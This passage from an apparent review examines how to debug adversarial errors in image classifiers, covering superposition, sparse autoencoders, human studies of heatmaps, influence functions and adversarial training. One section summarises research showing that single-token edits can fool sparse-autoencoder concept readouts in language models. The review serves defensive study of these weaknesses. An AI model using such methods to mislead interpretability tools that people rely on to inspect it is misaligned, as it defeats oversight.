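Nobody has a list of the features in a real classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, the one place where the directions are known. Its weights give one direction per class. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of two to ten dimensions just before this layer. For every successful attack, they compared how far the perturbation pushed each class's logit up or down with how far the overlaps between the class directions predicted it would. They left out the original class and the wrong one, which would agree automatically.

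In one case the network mistook a truck for a car. The perturbation also pushed "horse" down and "ship" up, as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the averages for attacks with a budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions of the bottleneck | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
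| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations are high partly because the model has only two dimensions. Any effect on the ten logits has to pass through two numbers, so once an attack has moved those numbers from "truck" towards "car", the changes in the other eight logits are already determined. The correlations show that interference determines which other logits an attack affects, but they don't show that interference made the attack possible.

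The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. The widest bottleneck had a fifth of the overlap of the narrowest, yet accuracy under attack hardly rose. As a share of the images the network classified correctly without an attack, it fell from 20% to 15.5%. Stevinson and colleagues read these figures as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with the wider bottleneck. But the figures also suggest that overlap between the class directions was not the main reason these networks were vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers may have been the main reason, but the feature directions in those layers are unknown.

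Which classes are bystanders may also be harder to predict in better networks. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in similar ways from run to run, with "cat" close to "dog". Stevinson and colleagues then fine-tuned a network pretrained on 14 million other images. Its accuracy came close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that changed with every run. A debugger who learned that the "horse" class affects the "truck" class in one such network could not expect the same in the next.

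Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to the earlier layers of ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, meant to separate overlapping features, that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. At any number of active directions, it reproduced the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of an ordinary one. They take this to mean that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition, and could think of no other explanation.

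They admit that this is a proxy and that nobody knows how to vary superposition directly in a real network. So they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, while a debugger needs to know whether superposition affects robustness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in many networks that may be something other than superposition.

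### Feature counts and network width

If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not always reduce the number of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer, worked out the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each feature $i$ receives, and computed an effective number of features from the entropy of these shares:

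$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$F$ is 8 if eight features have equal shares, and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of the total. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it cut the number by as much as 60%, at least in networks with little spare capacity. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those with little become robust by dropping some.

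These results are evidence against the simple theory, but the number of features does not measure harmful overlap. A network could store more features and still arrange them more safely, as Gorton and Lewis suspected of their toy networks. The feature counts also depend on the quality of the autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts only for comparisons.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that deep and narrow networks are harder to attack than shallow and wide ones that need the same amount of computation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if crowded layers caused vulnerability. It also finds no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width alone. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that narrowing the last stage of an adversarially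 trained network can make it more robust, while narrowing the first two stages makes it less robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) also reports that wider networks are not better in every respect.

None of this refutes the theory, but it doesn't easily confirm it either. We can't judge how crowded a layer is from its width unless we also know how many features it stores, and a deep network may spread its features over more layers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and are similarly cautious. They accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary, or even common, in deep networks generally.

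### Naming the features behind one error

Whatever share of adversarial errors superposition explains, a debugger would like to see which features changed in a particular image. Sparse autoencoders seem made for this. In their basic form they turn a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list $z$ and rebuild the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

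Training minimises $\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises differences between $x$ and its copy $x'$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each $d_i$ may be the direction of a feature, and people name it after the images that activate it most. A debugger could then compare $z$ for the clean and adversarial images.

Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt on CLIP, using autoencoders that represent a 768-dimensional layer with 49,152 features. They used 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images to check whether the autoencoder's copy of the activations preserves the error, and found that it mostly does. When they passed the copy to the rest of the network, only 1% to 2% of the adversarial images regained the right label at layers 2, 5 and 8. At layer 11 the figure was 11%, but the copy also caused 14% of the clean images to be misclassified. The features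 should therefore include the cause of the error, or at least its effect on the layer. They then compared how many features were active and how far the sets overlapped, but these comparisons don't identify the cause of any one error.

The list of active features may be too long for a debugger to read. In the last stage of their ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features on clean photographs and 351 after projected gradient descent. A debugger would have to interpret at least 225 new features in a typical case. The one-step attack raised the average only to 128, so a normal count does not rule out an attack.

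The names are not reliable either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for CLIP with untrained random ones. Some features of the trained autoencoders clearly stood for a single concept, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous and not always clearly different from those of the random ones. In a language model, an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.67 at detecting known concepts with a single feature, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a given direction in a language model. People found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions. Shi and colleagues also report that a second training run can produce different individual features for the same network, so two debuggers using separately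 trained autoencoders may get different lists of features.

Attackers can also change the list of active features while leaving the model's own activations mostly unchanged. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on language models by replacing or adding a single token, which is a word or part of a word. They tried to change the list as much as possible, to make it resemble the list for an unrelated text, and to switch chosen features on or off. In most of these set-ups they succeeded without notably affecting the language model's activations. Ghorbani and colleagues had found the same weakness in heatmaps. An attacker can make many more small changes to a picture than to a sentence, so there is little reason to expect autoencoders for images to be more stable.

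Even a perfect autoencoder would miss the cause in the five-class example. The five directions of the pentagon add up to zero, so equal evidence for every class cancels out in the plane. The clean input therefore lands on the same point as an input with 0.8 panda, 0.4 gibbon and nothing else. The attack moves it to the point for 0.55 panda and 0.65 gibbon. An autoencoder that knew the five true directions and preferred short lists would report those two numbers. The debugger could read them easily but would learn only the network's wrong answer. The attacked input actually contains 0.93 panda and 0.67 gibbon, along with bus and teapot evidence that the autoencoder would not report. To find that evidence, the debugger would have to look at the input itself, before the network compresses five numbers into two.

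## What people can work out from the image and the explanation

A faithful explanation helps a debugger only if the debugger can understand it, and testing that requires experiments with people. Researchers have mostly measured three abilities: guessing the label a network gave an image, predicting when a network will be wrong, and judging whether a model is fit for use. Debugging also requires naming the cause of an error, which people may be unable to do even if they have all three abilities. For example, someone may guess that a network labelled an orange-yellow blob "bagel" without knowing whether the colour or the shape mattered more.

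### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some strange images and asked them to guess the labels. Four of their experiments used the same 48 patterns, which, like the "starfish" and "baseball" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, had been produced by an evolutionary algorithm to fool AlexNet. In the first experiment, 200 participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one picked at random from the other patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The table shows how many participants did better than chance, and on how many images participants did so collectively, in this and five further experiments.

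| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | Choose between AlexNet's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The same 48 | Choose between AlexNet's first and second choice | 91% | 71% |
| The same 48 | Guess AlexNet's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 79% |
| The same 48 | Say what the image is, from the same list | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images that look like television static | Find the image that matches a label | 81% | 100% |
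| 100 altered handwritten digits | Guess the network's wrong digit | 89% | 73% |

Scoring above chance takes little agreement when there are many options. With 48 labels, chance is about 2%, so a participant who matched AlexNet on just two of the 48 patterns would score above it. More informatively, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns in that experiment, against about 10% by chance.

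*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the conclusion. It describes the agreement between people and networks as weak and highly variable, and attributes what remains to educated guesses, in which people notice something superficial, such as a colour, and pick the option that best fits it from a short list. Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection. In their second experiment, for example, people chose between "bagel" and AlexNet's second choice, "pretzel", which would also suit a curved golden shape. People still did better than chance on most patterns, but on fewer than before.

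The critics ran five experiments, varying the images, the answer options, the algorithm that made the images and the data used to train the network. When they controlled for all of these, agreement fell to near chance. They also tested images to which several networks confidently gave the same label. People seldom chose that label, especially when the other options shared superficial features with the image. So people can sometimes see what led to a label, as with the red stitching of the "baseball", but the high scores depended heavily on which wrong answers were offered.

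None of this carries over easily to the panda. In the altered digits, up to 14% of the pixels had changed, often in places that matter for reading the digit. Zhou and Firestone also tested photographs with a visible patch of noise in one corner, and such patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the wrong class. When the perturbation is invisible, a person has only the original picture to go on. An attacker could make a network label the panda either "gibbon" or "bus". If the two altered pictures look identical, a person who must choose between these labels will be right half the time on average, like the user in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues who sees the same attribution for two different models.

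This argument assumes that the perturbation has no effect on human vision, which may be slightly wrong. Buckner describes how Elsayed and colleagues (2018) perturbed images to fool people who had little time to look. People often classified one perturbed picture of a cat as a dog. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtle perturbations can influence people's judgement.

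Such effects suggest that human vision also responds to patterns in some perturbations. But a debugger can look at a picture for as long as they need, so an effect on hurried viewers may not help them. A small shift in a group's answers also doesn't give any one person an explanation they could write in a bug report.

### Predicting when the network will be wrong

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people foresee errors. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs and the unaltered but misleading photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues had collected. In each of 89 trials, participants saw a photograph and two labels and predicted which label a ResNet-50 had chosen. If the network was wrong, the labels were the true one and the network's choice, such as "accordion" and "breastplate". If it was right, the labels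 were the true one and the class the network most often confused with it.

The 160 participants were split evenly into four groups. One got no explanation, one got heatmaps, one got four example photographs, and one got both the heatmaps and the photographs. A program chose the photographs, two from each class, so that a simulated learner who studied them would arrive at the network's answer.

The results come as coefficients of a logistic regression, which add up to the log-odds of a correct prediction. For the misleading photographs, the log-odds were −1.06 without an explanation, and heatmaps added 1.01:

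$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.06}} \approx 0.26, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.06-1.01}} \approx 0.49$$

The same conversion for the other conditions gives these rates of correct prediction for a typical participant:

| Photographs | No explanation | Heatmap | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading photographs, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary photographs, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
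| Ordinary photographs, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people did far worse than chance on the network's errors, because they expected the network to give the label they would have given themselves. Heatmaps nearly doubled their score on the misleading photographs, to 49%, but that is about what guessing would achieve. The heatmaps therefore only removed people's wrong expectation, without giving them a clear new one.

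Much of that gain could come from general suspicion. If the heatmaps had simply made people readier to predict an error, by the same amount on the log-odds scale for every photograph, the rise from 26% to 49% would have come with a fall from 97% to 93% on the photographs that the network labelled correctly. The actual fall was to 95%, a difference small enough to be chance. For ordinary errors, the same calculation predicts a fall to 95%, which matches the result. The heatmaps therefore did little to help people tell errors from correct answers. The examples seem to have made people worse at it, since the calculation predicts 96% on the correctly labelled photographs and the actual figure was 88%.

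More suspicion can still be useful, because a network that needs supervision makes many errors. But suspicion doesn't help someone who already knows the panda's label is wrong.

In the study by Folke and colleagues, people saw a heatmap of the photograph they had to judge. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether people can apply what they learn from heatmaps to a new picture, which is closer to what a debugger needs. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training pictures and whether the network had been right about them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12 pictures.

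The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly and the group without them 55.1%, a difference of less than one correct prediction over 14 photographs. Even with heatmaps, people foresaw only 49.2% of the cases in which the network detected an animal that wasn't there, and 43.8% of those in which it missed one. Across all groups, participants again overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs.

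The heatmaps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features listed were things with a location, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among those who didn't. Participants without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as colour or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that a heatmap can't highlight such properties and may draw attention away from them. A perturbation that covers the whole picture has no specific location either, so heatmaps may lead people to look for the wrong kind of cause.

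### How a heatmap changes a person's mind

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by assuming the network will answer as they would. In their theory, people who see a heatmap compare it with the ones they would have drawn to justify each label, then shift their guess about the network's answer towards the label with the better match.

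The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule. Let $s_c$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the network's heatmap $e$ and the region that people would mark for label $c$. The probability that a person would give this heatmap as a reason for $c$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls as the match gets worse. With a true label $t$ and a wrong label $w$, the odds that the network chose the wrong one are then

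$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{heatmap})}{P(t \mid \text{heatmap})} = \frac{P(w)}{P(t)} \; e^{\lambda\,(s_w - s_t)}$$

Someone who starts with a 26% expectation of the wrong label needs the last factor to be nearly 3 to reach even odds.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on the same 89 photographs. One group predicted the network's labels without heatmaps, which gave the starting odds, and another predicted them with heatmaps. Other groups marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers and were more accurate than those of a version that ignored the heatmaps. In one trial, people expected "toaster" without the heatmap and "quill", the network's actual answer, with it.

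Heatmaps raised the share of the network's errors that people foresaw by 14 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct predictions by about 3 points when the network was right. They made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs. Folke and colleagues had found that heatmaps helped more with the misleading photographs than with ordinary errors, presumably because the highlighted areas looked stranger. In pilot work, Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of error, so they treated them as one.

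The formula gives a reason to expect little help from heatmaps on the panda image, though Yang and colleagues tested it only on unaltered photographs. A person asked to mark the part of the picture that would justify "gibbon" would presumably circle the only animal in it, as they would for "panda". Any heatmap is then equally similar to both marked regions, so the last factor is 1 and the person's expectation doesn't change. A uniform heatmap, like the toy classifier's, would be almost as uninformative for other pairs of labels, because its similarity to a marked region depends only on the region's size.

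### Judging whether a model is ready for sale

A debugger may also have to decide whether a whole model is defective. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from the gradient, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of the gradient map.

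One model was normal. Another had been trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua. The test pictures had these backgrounds too, so the labels would mostly have been right and the heatmaps were the main clue to the fault. With gradient maps or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the faulty one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the faulty model had a slightly higher average. Most participants said the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model.

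Participants rejected the other defective models more firmly. A model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, depending on the type of heatmap. Participants also rejected a model whose last layer had random weights, and a normal model that had to classify breeds it had never seen in training. But their main reason was that the predicted labels were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heatmaps. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped participants beyond what the predicted labels told them. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on labels in a field they know nothing about.

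An adversarial error resembles these last cases, because anyone who sees a panda labeled "gibbon" can tell that the label is wrong. The study did not include perturbed images among its bugs, but its results suggest that people would reject the label without learning anything from the heatmap.

A later experiment, reported in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), did include a group without explanations. The 200 participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale, and researchers warned half of them that the model might rely on a misleading signal in the pictures. Participants who got explanations saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or the output of TCAV, which measures how much a label depends on a concept the user chose. The table gives the median ratings.

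| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. TCAV can confirm a user's suspicion, but the user has to name the concept to test.

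A highlighted area is weak evidence that a model relied on it. In the same work, the researchers added a text tag to pictures and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. They used models that ignored the tag and models that clearly relied on it, meaning that adding the tag moved more than 85% of pictures from other classes into the class associated with it. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps' similarity to the ideal was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected both models.

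All three kinds of explanation worked better for visible signals such as the tag than for a blurred background. Heatmaps and TCAV often failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew what to look for. An adversarial perturbation is harder to see than blur, and a debugger usually has no description of it to test.

### Perturbed images with an explanation

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps, found in a search in February 2024. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect in at least one condition. The percentages overlap because many studies had mixed results, and they don't reflect the size of the effects. Müller also sorts the results by task. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in the model. They did not help in the three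 studies where people had to understand why a network misclassified certain images, such as photographs of two similar species of fox.

Müller suggests that heatmaps failed in such cases because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. Gu and Tresp reported that heatmaps also looked almost identical for clean and adversarial images, so they may not help someone debug the panda example. The review also describes the misleading photographs used by Folke and colleagues as adversarial attacks, but nobody had altered them, so their study provides no direct evidence about perturbations.

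Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people perturbed images together with explanations. From each of two collections, one of general ImageNet photographs and one of dogs, they chose 150 pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 that projected gradient descent had altered until the network misclassified them. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit, because saving the pictures as JPEG files undid most weaker attacks. The 320 participants, who were not experts, saw a picture with the network's label and confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. They then judged whether the label was right.

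The explanations included heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence. One group saw a heatmap that marked the most prominent object and was made without using the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dogs |
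|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the pictures in each collection had a wrong label. If participants saw them in the same proportions, someone who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 67%, better than any of the groups did on dogs. On the ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM was no better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier, so people seem to have learned little from it about what the classifier had done. On the perturbed dog pictures alone, people did best when they saw only the confidence score.

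The table does not include the gradient, integrated gradients or SHAP, the explanations a debugger might most want to test. Nguyen and colleagues tried all three in a pilot study but dropped them because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful to participants.

Even in this experiment, people only had to judge whether the label was right. They can see from the picture that a panda labelled "gibbon" is mislabelled, without knowing anything about the network. None of the other experiments here combined perturbed images with an explanation, and Müller lists no task in which people name the cause of an adversarial error. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on whether an explanation helps people find that cause. The poor results on easier tasks make it unlikely that the usual heatmaps help, but those results don't show whether other kinds of explanation would.

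Such an experiment would be hard to score, because researchers seldom know what caused an error. They could start with errors they had built in. Göpfert and colleagues confined their attacks to one region, so the location is known, and the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues have known features. For real classifiers, researchers could ask participants which further changes to the picture would restore the correct label, then make those changes and run the network again. A participant who had found the cause should predict the results better than one who had seen only the picture and the label.

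## Finding the cause and repairing the model

Programmers usually debug in five steps: they reproduce the error, localise it, find its root cause, fix it, and check that the fix holds. With the panda that GoogLeNet labels "gibbon", only the first step is easy. The steps work much better on a faulty network that Adebayo and colleagues trained to tell birds from dogs. They pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so the network could label the pictures correctly from the background alone.

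### One error in five steps

A network gives the same label whenever it receives the same numbers, so a debugger can reproduce an adversarial error in one run, but needs the exact numbers to do so. Saving pictures as JPEG files undid most of the weaker attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, so a user who attaches a JPEG to a bug report may send a picture that the network classifies correctly. The background error is easier to share because almost any picture of sky triggers it. On pictures of sky or bamboo without an animal, the network's answer still matched the background 97% of the time.

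Programmers often localise an error by cutting down the failing input until only the part that triggers the error remains. This works for the birds and dogs because the network gives the same answer when the animal is removed. Heatmaps also highlight the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with a reference map based on the background alone. The average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical and a random map scores almost zero.

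Reducing the toy classifier's adversarial image to a minimal set of altered pixels doesn't isolate the cause of the error. If the debugger restores the 10,000 pixels one at a time, the label stays wrong until half of them are back to their original values. Any 5,001 altered pixels are enough to cause the error, so a second search that restores pixels in a different order ends with a different set.

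A debugger can see the cause of the background error in the training pictures, where every bird has sky behind it. Several mechanisms could explain the panda error, and one image rarely shows which one does. Crawford and colleagues' measure can show whether other networks react to the same perturbation, but not what pattern they react to.

Once the debugger knows about the bamboo, the fix is to add pictures of dogs in other places. Adebayo and colleagues also mention penalising the network during training for attributions in the wrong area, but the panda has no wrong area to penalise. Training on the altered panda with its correct label might stop that one perturbation from causing an error, but the same photograph has many others.

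Checking a fix is also harder for adversarial errors than for the background error. New photographs of dogs in streets and gardens give a fair estimate of how often the background error still occurs. But a fix for adversarial errors holds only if no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, and random trials almost never find the perturbations that do, so the test result depends on how good the attack is. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its CIFAR-10 list includes four networks from published defences whose accuracy under attack is between 0% and 1.4%. A mathematical proof can replace the attack, but one network on the list with a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

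### Where an adversarial error belongs

Adebayo and colleagues define a bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes a model give wrong answers or learn associations that cause errors. They sort bugs by the part of the process that contains the defect:

$$\text{training: } L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}};\, \theta) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } y = f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$$

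Data contamination is a defect, such as the bamboo, in the training images or their labels. Model contamination is a defect in the weights $\theta$, for instance when faulty code resets a trained layer to random values. Test-time contamination is a defect in the new input, for instance when someone prepares it differently from the training images.

The rival accounts of adversarial examples put the error in different places, and most of them fit the scheme badly.

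| Account | Closest kind of bug | Problem with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of tiny changes add up (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Test-time | The altered picture is still a clear picture of a panda |
| Networks use non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Data | The features also predict the right label on new pictures |
| The network memorised wrong labels (Nakkiran) | Data | None |
| Feature directions overlap (Elhage and colleagues) | Model | The weights may be the best possible for a layer of that size |

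Only Nakkiran's example contains a clear defect, because 10% of the labels were wrong. In the other three accounts, the training data can be accurate, the weights can be exactly what training rewards, and a person would accept the input as valid. The scheme leaves out one candidate, the loss $L$. Ordinary loss counts errors on the training images but does not penalize errors on very similar images. A programmer would call this a missing requirement. It is compatible with all three accounts and explains why a debugger may find nothing broken in the data, the weights or the input.

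How people classify the fault affects how they try to fix it. Those who treat the perturbation as test-time contamination try to filter inputs, while those who blame the training data try to clean it. Cleaning has not been enough so far, since a network trained on the filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues had almost no robustness to perturbations of the usual size.

### Tracing an error to training images

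Heatmaps are a poor guide to defects in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues mislabeled 10% of their bird and dog pictures, trained a network on them, and compared its heatmap for a picture with the heatmap from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every heatmap method.

Influence functions address the training data directly. They estimate how much the loss on a test input would change if the network had trained without a particular example $z$:

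$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. $H$ is enormous for a deep network, so some later methods leave it out and compare the two gradients at several saved stages of training. The debugger gets a ranked list of training examples. Adebayo and colleagues cite Koh and Liang (2017) on finding mislabelled examples, where the list leads directly to a repair because someone can correct the labels and retrain.

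The list is much less useful if the cause is a faint pattern in every picture. In the earlier cat and dog example, the classes differed by only 0.01 in each of 5,000 pixel pairs. Suppose a simple classifier trains on 10,000 such pictures and weights each pair by the average of label times brightness difference. Each training picture then contributes a small amount to the logit of an attacked cat. The pattern accounts for about 0.00005 of this, nearly the same for every picture. Chance matches between unrelated pixel differences typically account for about 0.0006, more than ten times as much. So pictures reach the top of the list mostly by chance, and deleting the top hundred would leave the pattern in the other 9,900.

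The background error is also spread over the whole training set, but the list still helps there because a person can see bamboo in whichever dog pictures rank highest.

### Comparing neurons on clean and attacked inputs

A debugger can look for neurons that behave differently under attack, instead of searching the training data. The expert who examined the panda labelled "guenon monkey" did this by hand, and *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich et al., 2025) automates it. The system records a graph for each of many clean and adversarial inputs. The graph's nodes are the network's neurons, with their activations, and its edges are the weights between them. The system then compares the activations and uses a second network, designed for graphs, to find the nodes and edges that distinguish the two groups.

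The system then tries changing or switching off those neurons and connections while the network runs, without altering any weights. After each change, it checks whether the network still works on ordinary inputs and is more accurate under attack. Across image classifiers and malware detectors, changes to a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. In some cases, switching off one neuron raised it by 20%.

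This repair came from an investigation, which is rare for adversarial errors. The gain from a single neuron also suggests that an attack's effect can be concentrated inside a network even if the perturbation covers the whole picture. But the investigation ends with a list of neurons, and the debugger still doesn't know what in the picture activated them. The list also describes a collection of attacked inputs, so it may not apply to the one error in the bug report. Since an attacker can compute new gradients through the repaired network, the repair holds only if new attacks on that network also fail.

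### Comparing the wrong answer with the right one

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a debugger can look for the first token that goes wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, built a method on this. They explain the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a better one:

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(t_{\text{wrong}}) - \ell(t_{\text{right}})$$

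Gu and Tresp's difference maps for image classifiers use a similar idea. Tan and colleagues pass this difference back through the network layer by layer and divide it among the input tokens. This produces a heatmap over the text and a graph of how the contributions flow between layers.

Finding the wrong token and its replacement is the hard part. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The model also had to reach a correct answer after the researchers inserted the replacement. Finally, the wrong token's logit had to be more than 1 higher than the replacement's, so the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the replacement's probability.

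| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Multi-step tasks with long inputs (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

The strict form of the method applied to about a fifth of the 926 failures, all from models with at most four billion parameters. Even for those, Tan and colleagues report informative signals only in some cases and call the method "not universally applicable". Its output describes a failure, but the debugger still has to work out what to change in the model.

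These were ordinary benchmark failures with no attacker, but the replacement test is still useful because it confirms by experiment that one particular token led to the wrong answer. An image classifier gives its whole answer in a single step, so it has no intermediate point to test this way.

### Repair without a diagnosis

The most successful repair skips the search for a cause. Adversarial training changes the loss itself, so that the network has to get the label right even for the worst perturbation within the budget. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

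$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i, y_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum uses projected gradient descent to search for a perturbation of each training image that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, and neither step requires anyone to know which patterns the perturbations exploit.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures are for the top network on the same leaderboard, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

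| Data and budget | Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a network of a billion parameters and more than a billion training images. Their network also resisted kinds of perturbation absent from its training better than earlier networks did. But the repair is far from complete, because attacks still succeed on about 21% of the images that the best CIFAR-10 network otherwise classifies correctly, and the maximum perturbation allowed on ImageNet is only half as large as on CIFAR-10.

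Even these numbers depend on the attack. A network called MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 list with 75.3%, but an attack adapted to its special component reduced this to 73.1%.

### The price of robustness

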